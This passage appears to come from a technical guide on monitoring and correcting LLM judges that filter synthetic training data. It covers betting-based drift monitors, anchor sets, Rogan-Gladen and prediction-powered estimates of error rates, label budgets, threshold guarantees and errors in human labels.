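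K<sub>new</sub> = K<sub>old</sub> × [1 + λ(g₀ − g)]

λ is the size of the bet. It can depend on earlier anchors but not on the one about to be scored, and it is always small enough that the capital cannot become negative. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using g − g₀ instead.

Suppose that the baseline is 0.5, λ stays at 1.5, and scores move in steps of 0.25. (Li's method adjusts λ as it goes.) The first gambler's capital might develop like this:

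| Anchor | Human label | Judge's score | g | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.19 | 1.58 |

If the judge kept marking half the anchors one step too low and the rest correctly, a gambler starting with a capital of 1 would reach 100 after about 54 anchors, or 270 new items. If its marks were one step too low as often as one step too high, the average multiplier would be exactly 1 and the bet would be fair. The capital would still usually shrink, because a gain of 19% followed by a loss of 19% leaves less than the starting amount.

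### Why frequent checks do not add false alarms

Li's monitor raises an alarm when any gambler's capital reaches 100. Suppose many gamblers play a fair game, each starting with 1 and quitting if they reach 100. Fair bets cannot raise their average capital above 1, so at most one gambler in a hundred can reach 100, however long they play. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds whether capital is checked after every anchor or once a year.

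Five criteria and two directions make ten games, so the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%. In general, the alarm line for R criteria and a tolerated overall false-alarm probability α is 2R/α, which gives 100 for R = 5 and α = 0.1.

An ordinary significance test lacks this protection. Its 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test on a sample whose size the researcher fixed in advance, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that anyone who keeps testing will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested them after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The false-positive rate rose far above 5% with ordinary tests but stayed below 5% with tests designed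 for repeated checking.

A common way to monitor a judge, which Li calls the industry default, is to run a 5% significance test on the most recent gaps each time a new gap arrives. When Li tried this on the anchors, it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% with a second dataset. The betting monitor raised one on 3% of streams in each dataset.

The betting monitor is slower because it needs more evidence. It took a median of 498 items to detect a change to a slightly more lenient judge, compared with 130 for the repeated significance test. But the repeated test's speed is of little use if it usually raises an alarm even when the judge has not changed. An older change detector, which Li tuned on separate streams to keep false alarms rare, detected this change in only 8% of runs.

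### Blaming the judge or the system

The quality monitor relies on the same strong judge, so a stricter judge can set off both alarms. Li's rule for assigning the blame depends on their order and on a guard window, a waiting period measured in items:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within the guard window after the quality alarm, the judge has changed.
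- If the quality monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor stays silent throughout the guard window, the system has changed.

When the judge and the system both change, the intended verdict is "judge", because a quality alarm from a changed judge is not trustworthy. This verdict does not rule out a problem with the generator, so the developer still has to recalibrate the judge and check the recent items again.

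### Tests on two judge changes

Li used HelpSteer2, a set of assistant responses with human ratings, and TL;DR, a set of rated summaries. The original strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change occurred at item 300. Each condition had 60 runs.

One change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The other kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt that instructed it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The table's results for the stricter prompt combine two sets of 60 runs, one in which only the judge changed and one in which quality also fell.

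| Change and correct verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient model: judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 50: judge | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 150: judge | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 300: judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Lower quality only: system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

(Li's text gives the perfect TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results list 120 runs.)

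Li calls the more lenient model a silent upgrade, although Flash and Pro are different lines of models. The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because Li's quality monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall. A more lenient judge could hardly have set it off, so the system was unlikely to be blamed. In a separate comparison, Li reports a detection rate of 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

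The stricter prompt is the better test because it pushed the quality monitor towards a false alarm. A longer guard window corrected most of the mistakes, and its main drawback was the extra time. Results were better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores more there, which set off the anchor alarm sooner.

All the runs drew on the same stored scores. They show how reliably the monitor detects these two changes, but provide little evidence about how it would handle others.

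Having too few anchors can be worse than having none, because the developer can get a confident but wrong explanation. With 50 anchors, scored once every 20 items, the monitor detected the more lenient model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially made the judge much stricter, the quality alarm usually came long before the anchor alarm, and the rule attributed the problem to the system rather than the judge in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR.

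### What the monitoring costs

Li reports costs as fractions of the cost of having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge adds 0.125, the 30% sample 0.30, and the anchors 0.20. The measured total was about 0.64, or 0.68 to 0.71 on HelpSteer2 with the longest guard window. A version that cost 0.21 missed most declines in quality. These figures exclude the cost of the human labels, which both datasets already had.

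Most acceptance gates could not save money this way, since their judge has to score every candidate. Scoring an anchor after every fifth candidate would raise the judging cost by 20%. A developer who produces data in large batches could instead score the whole anchor set before each batch. With 200 anchors and 100,000 candidates per batch, this would add only 0.2% to the cost.

### Changes that an average hides

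Li's monitor tracks the average gap, but an acceptance gate uses the judge's verdict on each example. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge on HelpSteer2, the average correctness score moved by less than 0.01, yet 30% of the individual scores changed.

A pass-or-fail gate can hide a change in the same way. Suppose that an anchor set has 100 valid and 100 invalid items, and that a new judge lowers s from 0.95 to 0.85 and raises f from 0.20 to 0.30. Both judges accept 115 anchors, so the average gap is the same, although the new judge is worse in both respects. Separate games for the valid and invalid anchors would detect this. (Li did not test this variant.)

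Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The largest change was from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading them would not have revealed the fault.

With Gemma, the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. These shifts nearly cancelled, so the average change was 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. No single correction to the scores could have restored the old ranking.

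Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls on anchors before a new version goes into use:

1. If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the judge barely separates sound items from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. If the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, keep the old judge or score everything again with the new one.
3. If only the general level has moved, adjust the scores or the threshold.

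They set the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, so the cut-offs are a starting point. Anchors can also misstate the size of a change. Gemma's average shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on the wider pool, while the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The anchors are good for detecting that a judge has changed, but setting a new threshold requires labels from the data it will apply to.

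### When the items change and the judge does not

A fixed test set cannot show that an unchanged judge, such as Chen and Pan's frozen image judge, does badly on new kinds of items. *PromptOps* calls this poor performance "judge drift", while Li uses the term for a change in the judge itself.

The *PromptOps* experiments used human-rated conversations, scored from 1 to 5, between customers and online-shop chatbots. Each stream had 500 items, and the mix of good and bad ones changed abruptly after item 214. The researchers compared two ways of deciding when to revise the judge's prompt. One was a fixed schedule, with revisions after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the first revision after the shift came 51 items later. The other was to revise the prompt whenever the judge's recent error exceeded a limit.

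They tested both on one type of shift, with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge and two methods of rewriting the prompt. The table shows the judge's average error in rating points.

| When the prompt was revised | GEPA (evolutionary search) | Rubric Synthesis (new scoring criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Error over the last 20 items reaches 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error over the last 50 items reaches 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

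Reacting to errors helped in most settings, especially with a short window and a low limit. But that combination also revised the prompt most often, so the gain may come partly from the extra revisions. Each condition had only three runs, and a human rating was available immediately for every item. A developer who labels 300 items a week would have to wait much longer for the same evidence.

Revising the prompt could also increase the error. In another type of shift, new scoring criteria had cut the error to 0.36 before the shift, less than half that of the original prompt. Just after the shift, the error was 1.10, far worse than if nobody had revised the prompt, and the next scheduled revision left it at 1.33. One likely reason is that the procedure chose new criteria by testing them on items from the previous interval, all from before the shift. The error had fallen to 0.44 by the end.

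A developer therefore needs both a fixed set and fresh samples to tell the causes apart:

| What has changed | Fixed anchor set | Fresh sample with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Agreement changes | Agreement usually changes |
| The kinds of items | No change | Agreement may fall |
| The share of bad items, but not their kinds | No change | Share of valid items changes |
| People's criteria | No change | Agreement may fall |

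New kinds of items and new human criteria look the same in this table. To distinguish them, people can relabel some of the old anchors without seeing the original labels. If the new labels differ systematically from the old ones, the criteria have probably changed.

### How an anchor set ages or leaks

Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically, in case people's criteria have changed. The developer then has to measure the baseline again, as after any deliberate change to the judge's model or prompt, because the monitor would otherwise report that change as a fault. Before switching to the new anchor set, the developer can have the current judge score both the old and new sets to check that the judge has not changed at the same time as the anchors.

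The anchor items also become outdated. If the generator has moved on to new topics, a judge update that affects only those topics will not show up on the old anchors. Even a topic the anchors cover can be hard to monitor, because Li's method averages over all topics. If a judge became stricter by 0.25 on one of six equally common topics, the overall average would move by only about 0.04, similar to the shifts that took around 500 items to detect. Newer anchors from the current generator would help, but they need their own baseline.

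Leakage is harder to notice. If a developer uses the anchors as examples in the judge's prompt, or chooses between prompts by their results on the anchors, the judge may improve only on those items. Netflix's weekly labels could not serve as anchors because they became part of its tuning benchmark. Li kept the anchors out of the quality monitor's calibration, but both datasets are public, so a future judge's training data may include the human ratings. Abraham and Bucknall warn that vendors may optimise for any fixed test that regulators adopt, and suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private. A developer can likewise hold back a second labelled set and use it only occasionally. If the judge agrees with people much more closely on the regular anchors than on comparable items in the reserve set, the regular anchors have probably leaked.

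## Estimating the error rate of accepted data and resetting the threshold

An anchor set can show that a judge has changed, but not how many invalid items are in the data the judge has just accepted, or where the acceptance threshold should now be. Answering both questions requires human labels on current items, which can be used in two ways. People can check a random sample of the data directly, or they can measure the judge's s and f, which the developer then uses to correct the pass rate of the whole pool.

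### Correcting the pass rate

The correction is the acceptance-rate equation from the first section, solved for θ:

q = sθ + f(1 − θ)

q − f = (s − f)θ

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, proposed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A gate with s = 0.96 and f = 0.75 passed 87.6% of the poor batch in the first section. The formula gives (0.876 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.60, the true share of valid candidates.

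θ describes all the candidates, while the valid share of the accepted items is sθ/q. That share is 66% here, so the error rate of the accepted data is 34%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw pass rate overstates θ when θ is below f / (f + 1 − s) and understates it when θ is above that value. For the lenient gate the value is 95%, so its pass rate overstates the quality of almost any realistic batch. The researchers also simulated a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The usual 95% intervals around the raw pass rate hardly ever contained the true value, while intervals around the corrected rate, based on 200 human labels, contained it about 95% of the time.

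### Checking the data or measuring the judge

The correction divides by s − f, so a weak judge magnifies every error in the measured rates. If people label n₁ valid and n₀ invalid items, and the judge has scored so many candidates that q is practically exact, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

[θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Suppose a developer can collect 200 labels for the poor batch. Checking 200 random candidates directly gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Using the labels to measure the lenient gate on 100 valid and 100 invalid items gives a standard error of about 10 points. The best split, roughly 80 valid and 120 invalid, only lowers this to 9.8, which is about the precision of 25 direct checks.

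The result reverses when the judge is more accurate. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, measuring the judge on 100 items of each kind gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Direct checking would need about 2.8 times as many labels to reach the same standard error.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested how often real judges are good enough that measuring them takes fewer labels than checking the answers directly. Eight models answered up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and each model judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs of judged and judging models. Measuring the judge would have taken fewer labels in only 6 of those pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, it would have taken fewer labels in none of the 56.

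A judge's high accuracy did not guarantee that using it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but measuring the judge would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. Accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate, because GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where direct checking would have taken 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of the wrong ones.

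The cost of running the judge reduces the benefit further. Measuring the judge saves money for the best pair if a human label costs more than about 9 cents, but for the pair that only just qualified, a label must cost more than $21.55.

In practice, the comparison is probably even less favourable to judges, because Choi and colleagues used answer keys in place of human labels and did not count the work of finding enough valid and invalid items to label. Invalid items can only be identified by checking, so in a batch with 7.5% invalid items, people would have to check about 1,300 random items to find 100 invalid ones. Those labels would already give a direct estimate of the error rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, leaving little to correct.

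Lee and colleagues worked out the condition for labels drawn at random. A judge that is equally accurate on valid and invalid items has to be right at least 85% of the time when half the items are valid and, by the same formula, about 93% of the time when 90% are valid. None of seven judges met the condition on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

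### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

The choice between the two methods is partly artificial, since a random sample with both human and judge verdicts contains both kinds of information. Prediction-powered inference uses both by taking the judge's average verdict over the whole pool and adding the sample average of the human verdict minus the judge's.

Suppose the lenient gate accepts 87.6% of a large pool. In a random sample of 200 items, it accepts 176 (88%) and people find 122 valid (61%). The human rate is 27 points lower than the judge's, so the estimated share of valid items in the pool is 87.6 − 27 = 60.6%. The human checks alone would give 61%. The method's estimate is lower because it adjusts for the sample, which happened to have a slightly higher acceptance rate than the pool.

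A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average in the pool − judge's average in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's verdicts. The best value depends on how closely those verdicts follow the human ones. It is about 0.46 for the lenient gate and 0.86 for the better one.

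In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The table applies their formulas to the poor batch, again with 200 labels and a very large pool.

| Method | Standard error, lenient gate (s = 0.96, f = 0.75) | Standard error, better gate (s = 0.95, f = 0.10) |
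|---|---|---|
| Direct checking | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 valid and 100 invalid items | 10.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | 3.5 points | 1.9 points |
| PPI++, random sample | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

PPI++ is the safest choice here because it does about as well as direct checking when the judge is bad and is the most precise method when the judge is good. But the lenient gate's verdicts add so little that a developer might as well ignore them when estimating quality.

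According to *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025), a judge can save at most half the labels when it is no more accurate than the model it judges. The better gate in the table saves more than half, but only because it is right far more often than the generator.

An important weakness of prediction-powered inference is that it needs a new sample whenever the quality of the data changes. In the good batch from the first section, people accepted 92.5% of the candidates and the lenient gate accepted 94.4%, a difference of about 2 points. Applying that difference to the poor batch would give 85.7% valid instead of 60%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give the right answer if s and f had stayed the same. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in simulations comparing the main estimators.

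### Reusing one calibration for several generators

The main practical argument for the Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore that a developer can measure the judge once and apply the result to many batches or generators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing the measurement this way can produce badly wrong estimates.

Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged two smaller models' answers to MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With one shared calibration, however, the corrected results put it 33 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge and 22 points behind when Gemma 4 31B was. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong answer. The raw pass rates were also wrong, but by less, putting Gemma 3 about 12 points behind.

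The judges were much better at telling correct from incorrect answers when the answers came from Qwen than when they came from Gemma. With Mistral Large as judge, s − f was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and with Gemma 4 31B as judge it was 0.53 and 0.18. Correcting one generator's data with rates measured on another therefore biases the estimate, and the bias is larger when s − f is small. In the poor batch, if a new generator's errors raised the lenient gate's f from 0.75 to 0.80 but the developer kept using 0.75, the estimate would be 69.5% instead of 60%. The same 5-point change in the better gate would add only 2.4 points.

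Labelling each model's answers separately helped but did not solve the problem. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by 14 to 15 points, about three times the true gap. With separate calibration, the Rogan-Gladen intervals for the difference were about 100 points wide or more, too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and the difference between models, with intervals for both. In biology, these figures clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics, they looked acceptable, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind even though the two models were practically equal. A developer reusing a calibration for a new generator should therefore first label at least a small sample of that generator's output, which reduces the expected saving.

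### How many labels are enough

For direct checking, the number of labels depends on the precision required. If v is the valid share and e is the margin of error, a 95% interval needs about

n = 3.84 × v(1 − v) / e²

If 90% of the items are valid, people need to label about 140 of them to estimate that rate within 5 percentage points, and about 385 to estimate it within 3. The size of the dataset hardly affects these numbers unless people check a large part of it.

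Methods that combine human and model verdicts also need enough human labels to work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 for each condition and refuses to calculate anything with fewer than 15. Even 30 labels give an imprecise estimate when used alone. If 90% of the items are valid, directly checking 30 gives an estimate with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points.

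Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, use ordinary intervals down to 50 labels. Below that, they use the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the data already collected. Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items and advises against them. The two sources tested different forms of the bootstrap, so their advice may not conflict. With fewer than 50 labels, the simplest approach is to check the data directly and use an exact interval or a Wilson interval, which works well for small samples of yes-or-no labels.

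Arawjo also gives a formula for how much the judge's verdicts add. If people have labelled n of N items and ρ is the correlation between judge and human labels, the result is about as precise as

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

human labels alone. For 200 labels in a pool of 10,000, the better gate in the table (ρ² = 0.73) raises the equivalent number to about 700. The lenient gate (ρ² = 0.10) raises it only to 221. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6, and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2.

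The correction is needed even when κ is high. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no verdicts, a biased judge with a κ of 0.81 led ordinary statistical tests to find a difference between two equally good sets of items about 37% of the time. This matters to anyone who uses pass rates to choose between two generators or prompts.

For all these figures, the labels used to estimate the error rate must be separate from those used to improve the judge's prompt, as with anchor sets. The developer must also fix the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume a fixed plan, although newer ones let each result influence which items people check next.

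### No errors found is not no errors

A check of a small sample may find no errors even when the accepted data contains some. If the true share of invalid items is x, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − x)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when x is about 3/n, so the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n after a clean sample. That limit is 10% for 30 checks and 1% for 300. In the text-to-SQL audit, all 160 records that Qwen passed were valid, but by this rule up to 1.9% of such records could be invalid.

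For the same reason, perfect agreement between people and a judge on 30 items proves little. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items, one wrongly accepted and one wrongly rejected, so that the calculation doesn't treat the judge as perfect.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a model judge to assess attempts to combine conflicting versions of a program. On 292 cases with human labels, the judge accepted no bad attempts but rejected about a third of the good ones. The paper concludes that the judge's acceptances can be trusted. Even if the judge had accepted all 292, the 3/n rule would allow an error rate of up to about 1%, and it accepted fewer, so the limit is higher. In a separate blind sample, a variant of the judge accepted 17 attempts, 2 of them bad. The 3/n rule covers only new items of the same kind, judged in the same way.

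### Resetting the threshold

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer sets the minimum score for acceptance. Developers can estimate how that minimum affects the error rate of the accepted data by having people label examples from each band of scores.

Suppose a judge has scored 10,000 candidates. It gave 5,000 a 9 or 10, another 3,000 a 7 or 8, and the remaining 2,000 a 5 or 6. People check 100 random items in each score band and find 97, 85 and 60 valid, respectively. The developer wants at least 90% of the accepted items to be valid.

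If the threshold is 7, five eighths of the accepted items come from the top band and three eighths from the middle one. The estimated valid share is

0.625 × 0.97 + 0.375 × 0.85 = 0.925

The standard error combines the uncertainty in both bands:

√(0.625² × 0.97 × 0.03/100 + 0.375² × 0.85 × 0.15/100) = 0.017

Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 89.7%. The estimate is above the target, but the developer can't yet be confident that the true value is too.

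| Lowest accepted score | Items accepted | Estimated valid share | 95% lower bound | Valid items discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5,000 | 97% | 92.4% | 3,750 |
| 7 | 8,000 | 92.5% | 89.7% | 1,200 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 86% | 83.2% | 0 |

(The first bound is exact, since the normal approximation is too generous with only three errors. The other two use the approximation.)

On this evidence, only a threshold of 9 is safe, but it would discard 2,550 more valid items than a threshold of 7. Collecting more labels is probably better. With 200 checks per band and the same results, the bound for a threshold of 7 would rise to about 90.5%. The 100 labels in the lowest band do not affect this bound. Moving them to the upper two bands, giving each 150 checks, would have raised the bound to 90.2%, which is just enough, but the developer would not know how many valid items the gate rejects.

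The developer should choose the size of the second sample beforehand. Adding labels until the bound passes 90% would need a method designed for repeated checks, like the betting monitor in the previous section.

An average can also hide a score band with a high error rate. A threshold of 7 meets the 90% target only because the top band's error rate is so low, and 450 of the 600 invalid items accepted at that threshold have scores of 7 or 8. If the 3,000 items with those scores also cover a different topic or a harder kind of question, the developer may want to set a separate standard for them.

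The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how the labels are divided between bands. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 labels. Dividing the labels equally between bands gave a typical error of 4.56 points, because most answers were in a few large bands. Dividing them in proportion to band size reduced the error to 2.46 points, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from a simple random sample. The stated confidence was badly calibrated, but this did no harm because it was used only to form the bands.

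### Thresholds with formal guarantees

Trying several thresholds on the same labels creates another problem, since one of them may look good by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, solved this for judges that decide which of two answers is better. Their method accepts a verdict only when the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and it chooses the threshold as follows:

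1. People label a random calibration set, in their experiments 500 items.
2. Starting from the strictest threshold, the method counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it.
3. It calculates an exact upper bound on the true disagreement rate, like the bound for the proof slices, with a chosen risk δ that the true rate is higher.
4. If the bound is within the target, the method tries the next lower threshold. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

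Because the order is fixed, the developer can test many thresholds without raising the overall risk above δ. In the example with three bands, a threshold of 9 would pass, 7 would fail, and testing would stop there.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement and δ = 0.1, so the method should have met the target in at least 90% of runs. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it did so in 90.8%. Choosing the lowest threshold at which GPT-4-turbo's measured error was under 10%, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only 47.5% of runs. This is expected because a threshold chosen right at the limit is about as likely to be too low as too high. Trusting the judge's own stated probabilities met the target in 42% of runs.

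The drawback is that many items get no verdict. The method judged 55.7% of the pairs. To save money, it tried two cheap models first and used GPT-4-turbo only when their confidence was too low, so the cheap models decided more than half of the pairs it judged. It also replaced the judge's stated confidence with a better measure. It gave the judge examples of five annotators' choices, one annotator at a time, and had it predict what each would prefer. The average of those predictions was the judge's confidence.

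*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that the method assumes a judge is more often right when it is more confident, which is not always true. It trains a separate model to estimate confidence, and this met the target more reliably on all four datasets tested. On two of the datasets, no run that used GPT-4's own confidence reached the 85% agreement target.

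Another successor, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), has a judge with low confidence search the web for evidence and flag the item for human review only if its confidence stays low. The experiments excluded the flagged items and involved no human review, so they don't show how much work would be left for people. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from comparisons of two answers to comparisons of several. The judge first narrows the candidates to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people prefer, then picks from it or abstains. This would suit pipelines that generate many candidates and keep the best.

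*Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to synthetic training data. A generator writes several variants of each real example, and a scorer that needs little compute decides which to keep. A simplified version of the method starts with trusted labels for the variants of 99 real examples. For each example, the developer finds the lowest threshold that lets through no more than one bad variant. The developer then adopts the 90th lowest of these 99 thresholds. For a new example of the same kind, the chance of more than one bad variant getting through is then at most 10%. The full method also adjusts the threshold to each example, because some are harder to judge than others, and its guarantee is only approximate.

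Filtering this way improved the trained models' F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by up to 40 points over using no synthetic data and up to 4 points over other filters. The gain over other filters is the fairer measure of the method itself.

The guarantee limits the number of bad variants per example, not their share of the data. If only two variants of an example pass and one is bad, the limit holds even though that is half of the example's accepted data. When no trusted labels exist, Wu and colleagues can use an automatic quality measure instead, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as that measure.

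All these guarantees hold only if the calibration items resemble the items the judge will later evaluate, so a new generator or judge version requires a new labelled sample.

### Checking rejected items as well

Checking only accepted items lets people estimate the error rate of the finished dataset, but not how much valid data the gate rejected. Suppose a gate accepts 6,000 of 10,000 candidates, and a large sample shows that 95% of the accepted items are valid. If 400 of the 4,000 rejected items are valid, then s, the share of valid candidates that the gate accepts, is about 93%. If 3,000 are valid, s is about 66%. A sample of accepted items can't distinguish these cases. Without assumptions about the rejected items, θ, the share of all candidates that are valid, could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

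This is an extreme form of verification bias, the problem in the biopsy example from the text-to-SQL section. Reweighting solved it there, but reweighting can't work if nobody checks any rejected items. The Rogan-Gladen formula also fails, because the judge accepted every item in the sample, so the measured s and f are both 1 and the formula divides by zero.

Checking even a few rejected items can help show how much valid data a threshold discards. In the example with three bands, the developer learned from 100 labels that about 60% of the items scoring 5 or 6 were valid, so a threshold of 7 would discard about 1,200 valid items. Whether it is worth paying people to recover them depends on how rare or difficult they are, as with the discarded proof slices.

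### Estimating is not cleaning

Correcting the average doesn't remove any bad items from the dataset. If the poor batch had 1,000 candidates, the lenient gate would accept 876, of which 300 would be invalid. The Rogan-Gladen formula can recover the number of invalid items from the pass rate, but it can't identify which items they are. The regression across fourteen judges in the study of student programs had the same limit.

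Spot-checks by themselves remove very few invalid items. In the example with three bands, people would find 18 invalid items among the 200 they checked in the upper two bands. Deleting those 18 would leave about 582 of the 600 invalid items in the accepted data.

The estimate can show where further checking would be most useful. If people checked the other 2,900 items with scores of 7 or 8, they would remove nearly all of the 450 invalid items in that band, and the accepted data would be about 98% valid. Checking the same number in the top band would remove fewer than 90 invalid items.

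## Where human checks fall short, and what can replace them

Three points make a serious case against relying on human checks. People make mistakes, but the estimates in the previous section treat their verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this as an assumption, and also assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Developers can also test some kinds of data without human checks, and it is unclear how much a model gains when they remove invalid items from its training data.

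### Human-checked data that was 42% wrong

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) re-examines two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". FOLIO contains short stories with conclusions that may or may not follow from them. MALLS is a synthetic dataset of 28,000 pairs written by GPT-4, and its creators set aside 1,000 of them as a human-checked test set.

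Two reviewers with training in logic each examined half the items and then checked the other's half. They found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and in 42 of the first 100 items in the MALLS test set. In one MALLS item, the sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula means the reverse, that every relaxing vacation includes them.

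The FOLIO error rate is higher than the share of sentences that are wrong, because an item can be a whole story of about six sentences, and one mistake makes the whole item wrong. If each faulty item has one faulty sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong. MALLS items are single sentences, so its 42% is already a per-sentence rate.

Errors like these distort any measurement that relies on the labels. A judge that rejected exactly the 42 faulty MALLS items would appear to reject 42% of the valid ones, because the labels count those items as valid. When Brunello and colleagues tested three models as translators, correcting the formulas raised the models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. The strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, gained the most.

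The expert queries in BIRD-financial also had many errors, and so do other datasets, though FOLIO and MALLS may be unusually bad. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four models relabel samples from four datasets about factual consistency. Two of the authors then judged every item on which the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, without seeing the verdict or the label. They found label errors in 6% to 21% of each sample. The true rates could be higher, because nobody re-examined the items on which the models agreed with the original label.

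The experts agreed on only 76% of the disputed items (κ = 0.49) before discussing them and on 93% (κ = 0.85) afterwards. Crowd workers with no special training barely agreed beyond chance (κ = 0.07), so a spot-check by such workers would be almost useless as a reference.

### What wrong labels do to a calibrated gate

Choi and colleagues point out that if the human labels contain errors, s and f measure how often the judge agrees with the annotator rather than how often it is right. Even a small rate of labeling errors can make a good gate appear to perform poorly.

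If people check 10,000 items, of which 92.5% are valid, and mislabel a random 5% of both the valid and the invalid items, they will reject about 460 of the 9,250 valid items and 710 of the 750 invalid ones. Nearly 40% of the items they reject are therefore valid. The more accurate gate from the previous section (s = 0.95, f = 0.10) correctly accepts most of those valid items, but each acceptance counts as an error. Its measured f is 43% instead of 10%, while its measured s hardly changes.

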